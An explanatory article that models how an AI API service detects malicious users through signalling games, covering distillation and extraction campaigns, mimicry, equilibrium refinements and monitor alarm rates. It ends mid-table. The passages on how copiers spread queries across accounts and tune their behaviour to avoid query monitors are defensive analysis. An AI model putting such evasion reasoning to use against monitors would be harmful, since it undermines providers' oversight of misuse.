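# Signalling games for detecting malicious API users: pooling and separating equilibria when a service cannot observe user type

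## What problem does a service face when it cannot tell who is asking?

A signalling game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. One player has private information and acts first. A second player sees the action but not the information, draws a conclusion and responds. Economists have used such games since the 1970s to explain hiring, and security researchers have since applied them to fake accounts and decoy computers. They also apply to a company, here called the service, that sells access to a machine-learning model over an API (application programming interface), the channel through which a customer's software sends queries and receives answers. The service sees the queries but does not know what the customer intends to do with the answers.

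Two accounts can send the same prompt, telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with complete reasoning. One may belong to a retailer that wants to understand its sales figures, and the other to someone storing the answers to train a rival model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a similar prompt in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) as an approximation of prompts it had repeatedly seen from copiers. The prompt looks harmless on its own, and the copying became visible only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

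Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which many honest businesses could reach. Moonshot's accounts averaged far more, because its 3.4 million exchanges came through only hundreds of accounts. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the copying even harder to detect.

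### What malicious users want, and what mistakes cost

The copier's aim is model extraction, which means using a model's answers to build a copy of it. This is usually called distillation when the copy is trained on those answers. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Even NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory in which three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of illicit copying, accepts distillation in general as a legitimate research tool. The wrong therefore lies in distilling without permission, and a query does not show whether the user has permission.

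Other malicious users attempt membership inference, which means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data, such as a particular patient's file in a hospital's diagnostic model. Others want the model's help in doing harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance, biological misuse and cyberattacks. In one, a Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

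These aims produce different patterns of queries. Extraction takes a great many answers, while someone who wants help with a crime may need only a few good ones, and a membership attack may consist of repeated queries around a single record. A service that looks only for high query volume will therefore miss much of the misuse.

The service can make two kinds of mistake. If it answers a copier, it gives away part of what it paid to develop, and the harm may extend well beyond its own losses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) stresses that companies have released distilled models without safeguards that match their abilities, which could allow serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. If the service blocks an honest user, it loses a sale and perhaps a customer, and the user does not get the work done. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news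 report on the same defences, says that certain developers had to update their software, that a very small share of legitimate requests were blocked, and that users still had to pay for blocked requests.

### The decision with no signal at all

Each user has a type, honest or malicious, which only the user knows. Chance settles the type before play begins, which game theorists describe as "nature" drawing the type. Before the service has seen any behaviour, it knows only the prior, the probability it gives to a user being honest at that stage. The symbol π denotes the service's current probability that the user is honest, so π starts out equal to the prior.

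Let answering an honest user be worth *b* to the service, let answering a malicious user cost it *h*, and let refusing anybody be worth nothing. Answering then has an expected value of

π*b* − (1 − π)*h*

and this is zero or more exactly when

π ≥ *h* / (*b* + *h*).

With *b* = 1 and *h* = 4, the cutoff is 4/5, or 0.8. The odds that the user is honest must be at least four to one for the service to answer, because the harm from one bad answer cancels the gain from four good ones. Without a signal, the service must either answer everybody or block everybody. At a prior of 0.9, it answers everybody, including the one user in ten it would rather turn away, and gains 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per user on average. At a prior of 0.7, it would lose an average of 0.5 per user by answering, so it blocks everybody, including the seven in ten who are honest.

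The hard part of using the formula is choosing its values. Scoring a refusal as zero assumes that turning away an honest user costs the service nothing. If it costs 1 in lost future business, the cutoff falls to 4/6, about 0.67. The value of *h* depends on whose harm the service counts. Malicious users often pay like anyone else, so *h* is the harm minus the fee. A copier who does harm worth 5 and pays 1 gives the *h* of 4 used above. If 3.5 of that harm falls on outsiders and the service ignores it, *h* shrinks to 0.5 and the cutoff to one third, so the service will answer even some users who are probably malicious. According to 许, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens (the small units of text by which services charge) and said that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing, since distillers are paying customers.

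### How behaviour changes the belief

A signal is any observable behaviour that can shift π, such as the pattern of an account's queries or its decision to carry on after a refusal. The game runs in a fixed order. Nature draws the user's type. The user, who knows it, chooses how to behave. The service observes the behaviour, revises π, and then answers, blocks or degrades the answer. (NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a form of degradation in which suspected distillers receive subtly changed responses.) Both sides then collect payoffs, which depend on the type, the behaviour and the response. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) sets out the same structure with a benign or malicious "sender", who need not act in keeping with the type, and a "receiver", who learns about the type only from what the sender does.

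Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new belief. Let *H*(*s*) be the probability that an honest user shows signal *s*, let *M*(*s*) be the same for a malicious user, and let π₀ be the prior. Then

π(*s*) = π₀*H*(*s*) / (π₀*H*(*s*) + (1 − π₀)*M*(*s*)).

Suppose the prior is 0.9 and the signal is traffic that concentrates on one narrow capability. One in ten honest users produces such traffic, compared with six in ten malicious users. The signal therefore lowers π from 0.9 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.06) = 0.6. That is below 0.8, so the service should now refuse a user it would have answered before the signal. The ratio of *H*(*s*) to *M*(*s*) determines how far π moves. When the data-analyst prompt is seen once, that ratio is close to one, so π hardly changes.

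The calculation so far is the one a doctor makes when interpreting a test result. But malicious users, unlike a disease, can choose *M*(*s*), and they do so with the service's response in mind. Once a service starts to block concentrated traffic, for example, a copier has reason to spread the queries out. The service bases its beliefs on how users behave, while users base their behaviour on how they expect the service to act on those beliefs. To analyse this mutual dependence, game theorists look for an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own strategy while everyone else's stays the same.

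The model simplifies by giving each user one permanent type, but a real account can change hands. In one case in Anthropic's misuse report, an attacker ran operations for about three weeks on an API key stolen from another company, and the key's good reputation belonged to that company.

### Pooling, separating and semi-separating equilibrium

The usual solution for these games is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each type of user chooses its best strategy given how the service will respond, and the service chooses its best response to each signal *s* given its belief π(*s*) after seeing it. The beliefs follow from the users' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

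That last proviso covers behaviour that nobody shows in equilibrium. If *H*(*s*) and *M*(*s*) are both zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the service may believe anything. For example, a service might refuse all traffic from anonymous proxies because it takes proxy users to be malicious. Users of both types then learn to avoid proxies, so the service never gets evidence about proxy users and keeps its belief whether or not it was right. This freedom to believe anything is one reason a signalling game can have several equilibria, some of them implausible.

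In a pooling equilibrium, both types behave alike, so the service cannot learn a user's type from behaviour. The copier sends the same varied, moderate traffic as the retailer, so π stays at the prior and the service uses the same cutoff as it would with no signal. When a malicious user behaves as an honest user would, this is called mimicry.

In a separating equilibrium, the types behave differently, so the service can infer a user's type from its behaviour. The copier harvests answers in bulk and the retailer does not, so π goes to 0 for the copier and 1 for the retailer. The copier may do this even when it knows the service will recognise it, because it would lose more than it gained by imitating the retailer.

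In a semi-separating equilibrium, which lies between pooling and separating equilibria, a type randomises, so behaviour only partly reveals the type. If the copier sometimes harvests openly and sometimes imitates the retailer, open harvesting exposes it, while ordinary traffic raises π, but not to 1.

### Signalling and screening

In a signalling game, the informed player moves first, so the user acts and the service interprets the behaviour. In screening, the uninformed service moves first by setting terms, and users sort themselves by the terms they accept. An API screens users when it offers a small allowance to anyone and a large one to customers who prove their identity. It also screens them when it sets a penalty that they know about in advance. 许 reports that from 24 September 2026, Anthropic again charged for requests that its safeguards blocked, provided that the safeguard wrongly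 stopped fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A copier planning to try fifty phrasings now has to budget for fifty charges.

Real services screen users and read their signals at the same time, since they publish terms and then watch what people do under them. The distinction still matters for analysis because a service that screens can choose the terms that suit it best, whereas one that only reads signals must work with existing habits and expectations.

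### The origin in Spence's job market

The idea comes from Spence's (1973) *Job Market Signaling*, which considers an employer who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. A quantity *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second only *y*/2, and it makes nobody more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers do not acquire education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, the more productive ones acquire *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, and both conditions hold for any *y*\* between 1 and 2. The two groups then choose different levels of education, which confirms the employer's belief that workers with at least *y*\* are more productive.

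Any value in that range will do, so there are infinitely many separating equilibria, and the higher ones waste effort without sorting workers any better. An employer who could set the required education to screen workers could place it just above 1. The example also has pooling equilibria, in which every worker gets the same education and the employer learns nothing. Separation can leave everybody worse off than no signalling. If the two groups are equal in size, all workers would earn 1.5 without signalling, which is more than either group keeps under separation after subtracting the cost of schooling. Honest API users may likewise end up worse off because they have to prove that they are honest.

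Spence called a trait a "signal" if a person can alter it and an "index" if they cannot. A customer's country is a signal rather than an index because, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, a grey market of proxies lets users get round geographic restrictions.

Two of Spence's assumptions fit an API service poorly. He assumes that applicants enter the job market too rarely to have a reason to build a reputation, but an API account may return thousands of times. He also assumes that the employer learns how productive each worker is some time after hiring and can correct its beliefs, but a service may never learn how its answers were used. Anthropic traced the three campaigns it detected through network addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies. It said it knew unusually much about the MiniMax campaign because it had detected it before the resulting model was released.

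His central condition does carry over: a signal can separate types only if it costs the wrong type more than the right one. Security models show the same dependence on cost. Pawlick and colleagues describe a game in which a defender can disguise real computers as decoys, and decoys as real computers, at no cost. This game has no separating equilibrium. In a later version, disguise is costly, and separating equilibria exist for some values of the costs. On an API, a copier who disguises himself as a retailer has to collect answers more slowly or pay for more accounts, while a real retailer bears no extra cost to behave like one.

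## When will malicious users copy honest ones?

A copier spends time or money imitating a retailer, so imitation is worthwhile only if the copier gains more than it spends. That gain depends on how the service treats users who look ordinary, which depends on how many of them the service believes are copiers. A game in which the user and the service each make one decision captures this circular dependence and is small enough to solve completely.

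### A user who can continue or leave

The owner of an account that has been sending ordinary-looking queries can either keep sending them or leave the service for good. An open attack is not an option in this game. The service gives each user who continues either full answers or restricted ones, such as short conclusions without the reasoning that someone copying the model would want to train on. The payoffs are invented for illustration.

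| What happens | Service | Honest user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues, full answers | +1 if honest, −4 if malicious | 2 | 4 |
| User continues, restricted answers | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| User leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The malicious user's payoff of 1 for leaving represents what they could get from another provider or from a model that anyone can download. Honest users always continue, because even restricted answers are worth more to them than leaving. The remaining unknowns are the probability *m* that a malicious user continues and the probability *q* that a continuing user gets full answers.

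The service's gain and loss are the *b* = 1 and *h* = 4 used earlier, so the cutoff for full answers is again 0.8, and at exactly 0.8 the service does equally well either way. Since every honest user continues, its belief about a user who has continued is

π = π₀ / (π₀ + (1 − π₀)*m*).

### Pooling at a prior of 0.95

Suppose 95% of users are honest. Then π is 0.95 if every malicious user continues, and higher if any of them leave. The service therefore gives full answers whatever it thinks the malicious users are doing. Malicious users get 4 by continuing and 1 by leaving, so they all continue. This pooling equilibrium is the game's only equilibrium at this prior.

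The service earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 per user. It is right to answer everyone, even though it knows that one in twenty users is malicious. If it could see users' types it would earn 0.95, so not seeing them lowers its earnings by 0.2 per user. Honest users lose nothing. Malicious users get through because they are rare, and more skill would not improve their result.

### Why the types never separate completely

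Complete separation, in which honest users continue and malicious users leave, cannot be an equilibrium. If only honest users continued, π would be 1 and the service would give full answers to everyone who continued. A malicious user would then get 4 by continuing instead of 1 by leaving, so malicious users would continue too. The argument doesn't depend on the prior, so it holds at every prior short of certainty.

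That could change with malicious users' outside option, the payoff they get from leaving. If a rival gave away something worth more than 4 to them, they would leave and the types would separate. If leaving were worth less than 0, they would stay even for restricted answers.

### Semi-separating at a prior of 0.6

Pooling also fails when only 60% of users are honest. If every malicious user continued, π would be 0.6, the service would restrict everybody, and malicious users would do better to leave. If they all left, the service would answer fully and they would want to come back. In the only equilibrium, some malicious users continue and the service gives full answers some of the time.

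Malicious users are willing to do either only if both pay the same. Continuing is worth 4*q*, leaving is worth 1, and so *q* = 0.25. The service is willing to give either kind of answer only if π is exactly 0.8. Setting

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*m*) = 0.8

gives *m* = 0.375. Out of 100 users, 60 are honest and 40 are malicious. Of the malicious users, 25 leave and 15 continue, so 60 of the 75 who continue are honest, which is 80%. The service gives full answers to one in four of them.

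This solution can describe a real service even if nobody chooses at random. The 0.375 can be the share of malicious users who stay, and the 0.25 can be the share of accounts that get full answers under rules that users cannot predict. One weakness of the solution is that at π = 0.8 the service has no incentive to keep that share at 0.25, since any other share would give it the same payoff. A service that could commit to a policy in advance would face a different problem.

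### Who bears the loss

Honest users get 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875 each in this equilibrium, compared with 2 if the service could see types. The service would get 0.6 per user if it could see types, but here it gets 0 because the gain from the honest users it answers fully exactly cancels the harm from the malicious ones. Malicious users get 1 each, the same as if the service recognised them all and they left. Per 100 users, being unable to see types therefore lowers the service's total by 60 and honest users' total by 67.5, and leaves malicious users' total unchanged.

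The honest users' payoff also drops suddenly, from 2 at any prior above 0.8 to 0.875 at any prior below it. If the malicious share of users rises from 19% to 21%, honest users lose more than half of what the service was worth to them. The service's own payoff barely changes, since it was already close to zero.

In this model, greater harm from copying does not make the service less generous, because *q* depends only on the malicious user's payoffs. If copying does twice the harm, so that *h* is 8, *q* stays at one in four and *m* falls to 0.1875. If instead full answers become twice as valuable to malicious users, 8 in place of 4, the share of them who continue does not change, but *q* falls to one in eight and each honest user's payoff drops to about 0.69. The service's own payoff stays the same.

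### What separation requires

Continuing fails to separate the types because malicious users lose too little by it. They give up the 1 they could have had elsewhere and gain 4. A behaviour that makes them lose more might work better, so suppose that users can also keep an account under a low daily cap for some days before they ask for full access. Each day under the cap reduces an honest user's payoff by 0.1 and a malicious user's by 0.5, because a copier needs answers in bulk and a retailer mostly does not.

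A malicious user gains 3 by getting full answers instead of leaving, so six days or more of restraint is not worth it. An honest user gains 1.5 by getting full answers instead of restricted ones and will put up with up to fifteen days. If the service takes any length between six and fifteen days as proof of honesty, only honest users will restrain themselves for that long, so the service's belief will be correct.

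It is not enough for restraint to cost malicious users more than honest ones. If a day cost the malicious user 0.15, that would still be half as much again as it costs the honest user. But the malicious user would then hold out for twenty days, longer than any honest user, and no length would separate them. Write *c* for the daily cost of the signal and *G* for what a user gains by being taken for honest. Some length separates the types only if

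*c*(malicious) / *G*(malicious) ≥ *c*(honest) / *G*(honest).

Cheap accounts change the left-hand side of this condition, because a copier with a thousand accounts can keep each one under the cap and still collect answers quickly.

Economists call the general version of this condition single crossing. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, ranks the types and defines it to mean that whenever a lower type is willing to send a more demanding signal to get a better response, every higher type strictly prefers to do so. Honest is the higher type here, so if some stretch of restraint is worthwhile for a copier, it must be clearly worthwhile for a retailer. On a graph of signal against response, the two types' indifference curves (the combinations each type finds equally good) cross only once, which gives the condition its name.

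In *Signalling*, Kreps and Sobel (1994) prove that under single crossing, a higher type never sends a lower signal than a lower type does. Honest users therefore show at least as much restraint as malicious ones in every equilibrium. If both show the same restraint, the types pool, so single crossing makes separation possible but does not guarantee it. The condition also does not always hold. Kreps and Sobel point out that it is not natural in models of lawsuits, and it may be no more natural for an API whose honest customers include researchers who need many answers quickly.

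### Beliefs about behaviour that nobody shows

Once users can send a costly signal, the game can have bad equilibria that depend entirely on the service's beliefs. Suppose the prior is again 0.6 and malicious users have nowhere else to go, so leaving is worth less to them than the 0 they get from restricted answers. In one such equilibrium, everybody continues, nobody shows restraint, and the service restricts everyone. Honest users get 0.5 and malicious users get 0.

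No honest user tries ten days under the cap, perhaps because the service would assume that anyone who did was a malicious user copying honest ones, and would restrict them anyway. The honest user would then lose 1 in payoff and gain nothing. As with the service that refused all proxy traffic, no evidence ever contradicts this belief, so the arrangement is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

Kreps and Sobel describe the receiver in such cases as one who "threatens with beliefs". In Sobel's general construction, all types send the same arbitrary signal, and the receiver attributes every other signal to the worst type. This is an equilibrium as long as the worst type prefers pooling to sending any other signal. Cho and Kreps (*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, 1987) and Banks and Sobel (*Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, 1987) independently tried to rule out such equilibria by restricting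 what the receiver may believe after an unexpected signal.

### The intuitive criterion

The best-known restriction from Cho and Kreps is the intuitive criterion. After unexpected behaviour, the receiver must assign zero probability to any type that would get less from that behaviour than in the equilibrium, even if the receiver gave the most favourable response it could have any reason to give. The equilibrium fails if some other type would then be sure to gain from the unexpected behaviour.

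This reasoning applies to staying under the cap for ten days, which would reduce a malicious user's payoff by 5. Full answers are worth 4, so the best possible result is −1. The malicious user already gets 0, so no malicious user would try it. A service that sees ten days of restraint must conclude that the user is honest and give full answers. The honest user then gets 2 − 1 = 1, which is more than 0.5, so honest users will try it and the pooling equilibrium no longer holds.

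If users can choose any number of days, only one outcome survives. Honest users hold back for eight days, the shortest stretch that malicious users will not match, and malicious users do not hold back at all. Honest users get 1.2 and the service earns 0.6 per user. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, slides from a graduate course at MIT, gives Cho and Kreps's corresponding result for Spence's job market. With two types of worker, the criterion leaves only the separating equilibrium with the least education.

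The criterion does not always eliminate mimicry. In the example that made it famous, described with its payoffs in the blog post *Cho and Kreps* (2013), a man is "surly" with probability 0.9 and a "wimp" with probability 0.1. He gets 1 point for having his favourite breakfast (beer if surly, quiche if a wimp) and 2 points for avoiding a duel with an onlooker who wants to fight only wimps. The game has two pooling equilibria, one in which both types eat quiche and one in which both drink beer.

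In the quiche equilibrium, the wimp already gets the maximum payoff of 3, so he cannot gain by switching to beer. Anyone who orders beer must therefore be surly, so the onlooker should leave him alone, and the equilibrium fails. In the beer equilibrium, the surly man already gets 3, so anyone who orders quiche must be a wimp. The onlooker's threat to fight quiche-eaters therefore makes sense, and the equilibrium stands. The wimp keeps drinking beer he dislikes because it makes him look surly, just as a malicious user copies honest ones at a prior of 0.95.

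### The D1 criterion

The intuitive criterion cannot rule out a pooling equilibrium if a malicious user could conceivably gain by sending the signal. Suppose the service reviews accounts after six days, so that six days of restraint is the only signal available. Restraint lowers a malicious user's payoff by 3 and an honest user's by 0.6. If the service responded with full answers, a malicious user would have a net payoff of 1, which is better than 0, so the service may still suspect anyone who shows restraint, and the pooling equilibrium satisfies the criterion.

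The D1 criterion, which Cho and Kreps also introduced, requires the receiver to rule out a type if every response that would make that type willing to deviate would make some other type strictly prefer to deviate. In the example, let *q* be the chance of full answers after six days of restraint. A malicious user is willing to deviate by showing restraint when 4*q* − 3 ≥ 0, or *q* ≥ 0.75. An honest user is willing when 0.5 + 1.5*q* − 0.6 ≥ 0.5, or *q* ≥ 0.4. Any *q* that makes the malicious user willing to deviate makes the honest user strictly prefer to, so under D1 the service must treat restraint as proof of honesty. Honest users then deviate, and the pooling equilibrium fails.

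The types still do not fully separate, because if six days of restraint always earned full answers, malicious users would copy it. The remaining equilibrium is semi-separating. All honest users show restraint, as do 37.5% of malicious users, and the service gives full answers three times in four. Honest users' payoff is about 1.03 instead of 0.5, and the service's payoff is still zero.

Banks and Sobel reached a similar test through a legal example, which also appears in Banks's doctoral thesis, *Signaling Games* (1986), whose first chapter they wrote together. A defendant who knows whether they were negligent offers the plaintiff a settlement of 3 or 5. If the plaintiff refuses, the trial costs an innocent defendant 6 and a negligent one 11. In one equilibrium both types offer 5, because the plaintiff would take an offer of 3 as a sign of negligence and go to court. But an innocent defendant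 loses less at trial, and so would risk the low offer if the plaintiff accepted it one time in three, while a negligent defendant would need three times in four. A low offer is therefore better evidence of innocence than of negligence.

Under Banks and Sobel's milder condition, divinity, the plaintiff or the service need only keep the odds of the more easily tempted type from falling below the prior odds. After six days of restraint, the service would have to hold π at 0.6 or more. Since 0.6 is below the cutoff of 0.8, the service could go on restricting everyone, and the pooling equilibrium satisfies divinity. D1 removes this equilibrium only by going from "honest users are more easily tempted" to "this user is certainly honest", which is a large step to base on a comparison.

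Stricter tests than D1 add nothing here. *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (Cho and Sobel, 1990) shows that D1 is as strong as its main rivals when all types rank the receiver's possible responses in the same way. That condition holds here because the service has only two responses, and every user prefers full answers to restricted ones. D1 is useful when there are more than two types. If a service has retailers, bulk-querying researchers and copiers, for example, the intuitive criterion can fail to separate them. It rules out copiers as the senders of a signal only if they would not send it even to be taken for retailers, but a researcher who sends it can count only on being taken for a researcher. Wolitzky notes that D1 still selects the separating equilibrium with the least signalling in Spence's game for any number of types.

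### When pooling survives

Suppose that, instead of showing restraint, users signal by describing what they want the model for in a box on the sign-up form. Writing "sales analysis" is as easy for a copier as for a retailer. When the prior is 0.6 and malicious users have nowhere else to go, the service ignores the box and restricts everyone. This pooling equilibrium passes both the intuitive criterion and D1, because any chance of full answers would tempt both types equally to write whatever earned it. Kreps and Sobel show that this holds in general for signals that don't directly affect payoffs, because the receiver can always interpret a new message the same way as one it already gets.

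Interpreting what users write in the box more cleverly would not help. Sobel explains that messages with no direct effect on the sender's payoff can carry information only if the types want different responses, and here they all want full answers. Kreps and Sobel also describe a test by the economist Joseph Farrell, under which the receiver should believe a statement if exactly the types it describes would gain from being believed. "I am honest" fails this test because malicious users would also gain from being believed. If the service checked what people wrote, the game would be different, because lying would directly reduce a user's payoff.

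D1 can also support suspicion of unexpected behaviour. Suppose that behaviour is using an anonymous proxy, which lowers an honest user's payoff by 0.3 because of delays, but a malicious user's by only 0.1 because malicious users already run proxies. A malicious user would use one for a 2.5% chance of full answers, while an honest user would need a 20% chance. By this test, the service should assume that a proxy user is malicious, so D1 does not rule out the pooling equilibrium.

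The pooling equilibrium at a prior of 0.95 survives the intuitive criterion because honest users already get full answers without signalling, so no signal could improve their position. That depends on the service having only two responses. Suppose instead that it can grade access finely and sets a user's share of full access equal to π, much as Spence's employer pays workers what it expects them to produce. A share *a* is worth 4*a* to a malicious user and 0.5 + 1.5*a* to an honest one, and malicious users can again get 1 by leaving. In the pool, honest users get 1.925 and malicious users get 3.8. Moving from the pool to full access would add 0.075 to an honest user's payoff and 0.2 to a malicious user's. Spending slightly more than 0.4 of a day under the cap, about ten hours, would lower a malicious user's payoff by more than 0.2 but an honest user's by only about 0.04. Only honest users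 would gain by signalling this way, so the pool fails the intuitive criterion.

The equilibrium that replaces it is worse for honest users, who must now hold back for six days to keep malicious users away and end up with a payoff of 1.4. If the prior were 0.999, pooling would give them 1.9985, but they would still get 1.4 under the criterion, because how long they must hold back depends on how much restraint malicious users would tolerate, not on how many malicious users there are. Kreps and Sobel regard this as perhaps the least appealing feature of these results. In their example, even if 99% of used cars are sound, their owners must offer long warranties to distinguish themselves from the owners of the other 1%. Sobel suggests that when there are two types and the bad one is very rare, pooling may be the more plausible prediction. A service with few malicious users should therefore be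 slow to assume that its honest users will do a lot to distinguish themselves.

The reasoning behind the criteria has critics too. Wolitzky describes the intuitive criterion as an implicit speech in which the user tells the service what to infer from the surprising behaviour. One objection, which he calls the Stiglitz critique, is that if users can make such speeches, the model should include them. His alternatives include models in which the receiver observes signals with some error, or in which people experiment while they learn, so that every signal appears occasionally. These models fit a busy API rather well, because some honest users will stay under a low cap for their own reasons and the service will see them do it. To learn what the behaviour means, however, the service would also have to find out afterwards which of the users who stayed under the cap were honest.

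## How much can a monitor of queries reveal?

In the games so far, a copier who behaved like a retailer looked exactly like one. Real imitation is seldom that good, because the copier still needs answers worth training on, and the requests that produce them may differ a little from a retailer's in subject, phrasing or variety. A monitor is a program that searches for such differences and raises an alarm when it finds one. Its hit rate, β, is the probability of an alarm when there is something to detect, and its false-alarm rate, α, is the probability of an alarm when there is not.

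A monitor of queries has limited information. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten defences against the copying of language models. The three that inspect queries cannot use the answers, the copier's training method or the finished copy. They also need calibration on batches of harmless queries, so the reliability of their false-alarm rates depends on how typical those batches are.

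### One alarm among mostly honest users

Suppose alarms fire on 2% of honest users' queries and 10% of malicious users' queries, and 1% of users are malicious. If everyone sends the same number of queries, 10,000 queries include 9,900 honest ones, which set off 198 alarms, and 100 malicious ones, which set off 10. Fewer than 5% of the alarms therefore come from malicious users. Because malicious users are so rare, a single alarm lowers π only from 0.99 to about 0.95, which is still above the cutoff of 0.8 used earlier, so the service should go on answering.

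A stronger monitor matters only at some priors. If a monitor judges each user once, with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, an alarm divides the odds of honesty by three, and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by seven. Since the service wants odds of at least four to one, it will answer despite an alarm when the prior probability of honesty is above 0.923, and refuse even without an alarm when it is below 0.364. In both cases, the monitor doesn't affect the service's decision.

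Between the limits, the monitor may benefit some malicious users. At a prior of 0.7, a service without a monitor blocks everybody. With this monitor, it answers the 70% of honest users and 10% of malicious users who set off no alarm, and gains 0.49 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.37 per user.

### When lies leave evidence

That calculation holds users' behaviour fixed. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) lets the sender adapt to the detector. The sender has type 0 or 1 and sends message 0 or 1 as a claim about its type. The choice of message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. A detector raises an alarm with probability β after a lie and α after the truth. The receiver then guesses the type and gains if the guess is correct, while a sender of either type gains if it is wrong.

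With these payoffs, the types never separate completely, even when there is a detector, because a sender who revealed its type would lose every time. The payoffs suit the network defender described earlier, who disguises real computers and decoys as each other. They suit an API less well, because an honest customer wants the service to recognise them as honest.

In the worked case, β is 0.9 and α is 0.3. The receiver gains 15 from guessing correctly rather than wrongly when the type is 0, and 22 when it is 1. The equilibrium depends on which of five ranges contains the prior probability of type 1.

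| Prior probability of type 1 | Senders | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | Both types send 0, or both send 1 | Always guesses 0 |
| 0.09 to 0.19 | Both types send 0 | Always guesses 0 |
| 0.19 to 0.67 | Each type randomises | Takes account of alarms |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | Both types send 1 | Always guesses 1 |
| Above 0.83 | Both types send 0, or both send 1 | Always guesses 1 |

The boundaries are calculated in the same way as the service's limits. If both types send 0, an alarm triples the odds of type 1. The receiver is indifferent between acting on the alarm and ignoring it when *p* × 0.9 × 22 = (1 − *p*) × 0.3 × 15, where *p* is the prior probability of type 1, so *p* = 0.185. Below this value, the receiver ignores alarms. The two types cannot pool on message 1 in the second range, because the receiver would then conclude from a message of 1, even without an alarm, that the type was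 1.

In the middle range, the receiver believes messages that raise no alarm and disbelieves those that do. Suppose both types send message 0. Type 0 is telling the truth, so it fools the receiver only through a false alarm, which happens 30% of the time. Type 1 is lying, so it succeeds only when the detector misses the lie, which happens 10% of the time. If type 1 sent message 1 instead, it would be telling the truth and could fool the receiver through false alarms, raising its success rate to 30%. Type 1 therefore switches, so pooling on message 0 is not an equilibrium.

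Pawlick and colleagues show that pooling still fails if the receiver treats the unexpected message differently. If the receiver always made the same guess after message 1, one type could send it and succeed every time. If the receiver believed message 1 only after an alarm, both types would switch. With a more cautious detector, say β = 0.7 and α = 0.1, the truthful type is the one that leaves the pool, because it succeeds 10% of the time by telling the truth and would succeed 30% of the time by lying. Pooling survives in the middle range only if the detector misses lies exactly as often as it raises false alarms.

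The remaining equilibrium is semi-separating. At a prior of 0.28, type 1 tells the truth about 47% of the time and type 0 about 91%. The receiver believes every message that raises no alarm and disbelieves five in six that do. A truthful sender succeeds with probability 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.25. A liar succeeds when the detector misses the lie or the receiver disregards the alarm, with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25. Since every sender succeeds equally often with either message, the receiver's payoff stays the same even if senders behave unexpectedly.

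### Who gains from a better detector

Pawlick and colleagues measure a detector's quality by β − α. A higher value widens the middle range, in which the receiver pays attention to alarms. In their numerical experiments, the receiver never does worse with a better detector, and at any given quality it does best when the two kinds of error are equally common. Consistent with this, moving from β = 0.9 and α = 0.3 to β = 0.8 and α = 0.2 in the example leaves the quality at 0.6 but lowers the senders' success rate from 25% to 20%.

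Senders sometimes gain from a good detector as well. When only one computer in ten is a decoy, an intruder with a poor detector attacks every machine. An intruder with a good detector leaves some machines alone, including some real ones, which is better for the defender. The malicious users who got answers at a prior of 0.7 benefited similarly.

If correct guesses about the two types are equally valuable, senders in this game tell the truth at least half the time when false alarms are more common than missed lies, and at most half the time when false alarms are less common. This result covers the ranges with a single equilibrium. Senders tell the truth because a false alarm helps them fool the receiver, whereas a false alarm only causes trouble for honest API customers. The result therefore doesn't show that a service could encourage honesty by accepting more false alarms.

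Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, describe the detector as a second move by nature, with probabilities that neither player controls. On an API, the malicious user has some control over those probabilities, because milder queries set off fewer alarms. The service also has an advantage, because it may see thousands of queries before it has to decide.

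### Adding up alarms

Evidence from many queries is easiest to combine on a logarithmic scale. Let *L* be the natural logarithm of the odds that a user is malicious, ln((1 − π)/π). When 1% of users are malicious, *L* starts at ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.595, and it reaches 0 at even odds. If alarms on different queries are independent once the user's type is given, Bayes' rule turns into addition. With the original rates of 2% and 10%, each query changes *L* by

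ln(0.10/0.02) = +1.609 after an alarm, or

ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085 after no alarm.

A malicious user sets off an alarm on one query in ten, so their *L* rises by an average of 0.1 × 1.609 − 0.9 × 0.0852 = 0.0843 per query. Dividing 4.595 by 0.0843 gives about 55 queries to reach even odds. The first crossing comes a few queries later on average, because the alarm that brings *L* to zero usually takes it somewhat past zero. An honest user's *L* falls by an average of about 0.05 per query.

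If the malicious user behaves more carefully, both steps shrink.

| Malicious user's alarm rate | Step after an alarm | Step after no alarm | Average step | Queries to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.609 | −0.0852 | 0.0843 | 55 |
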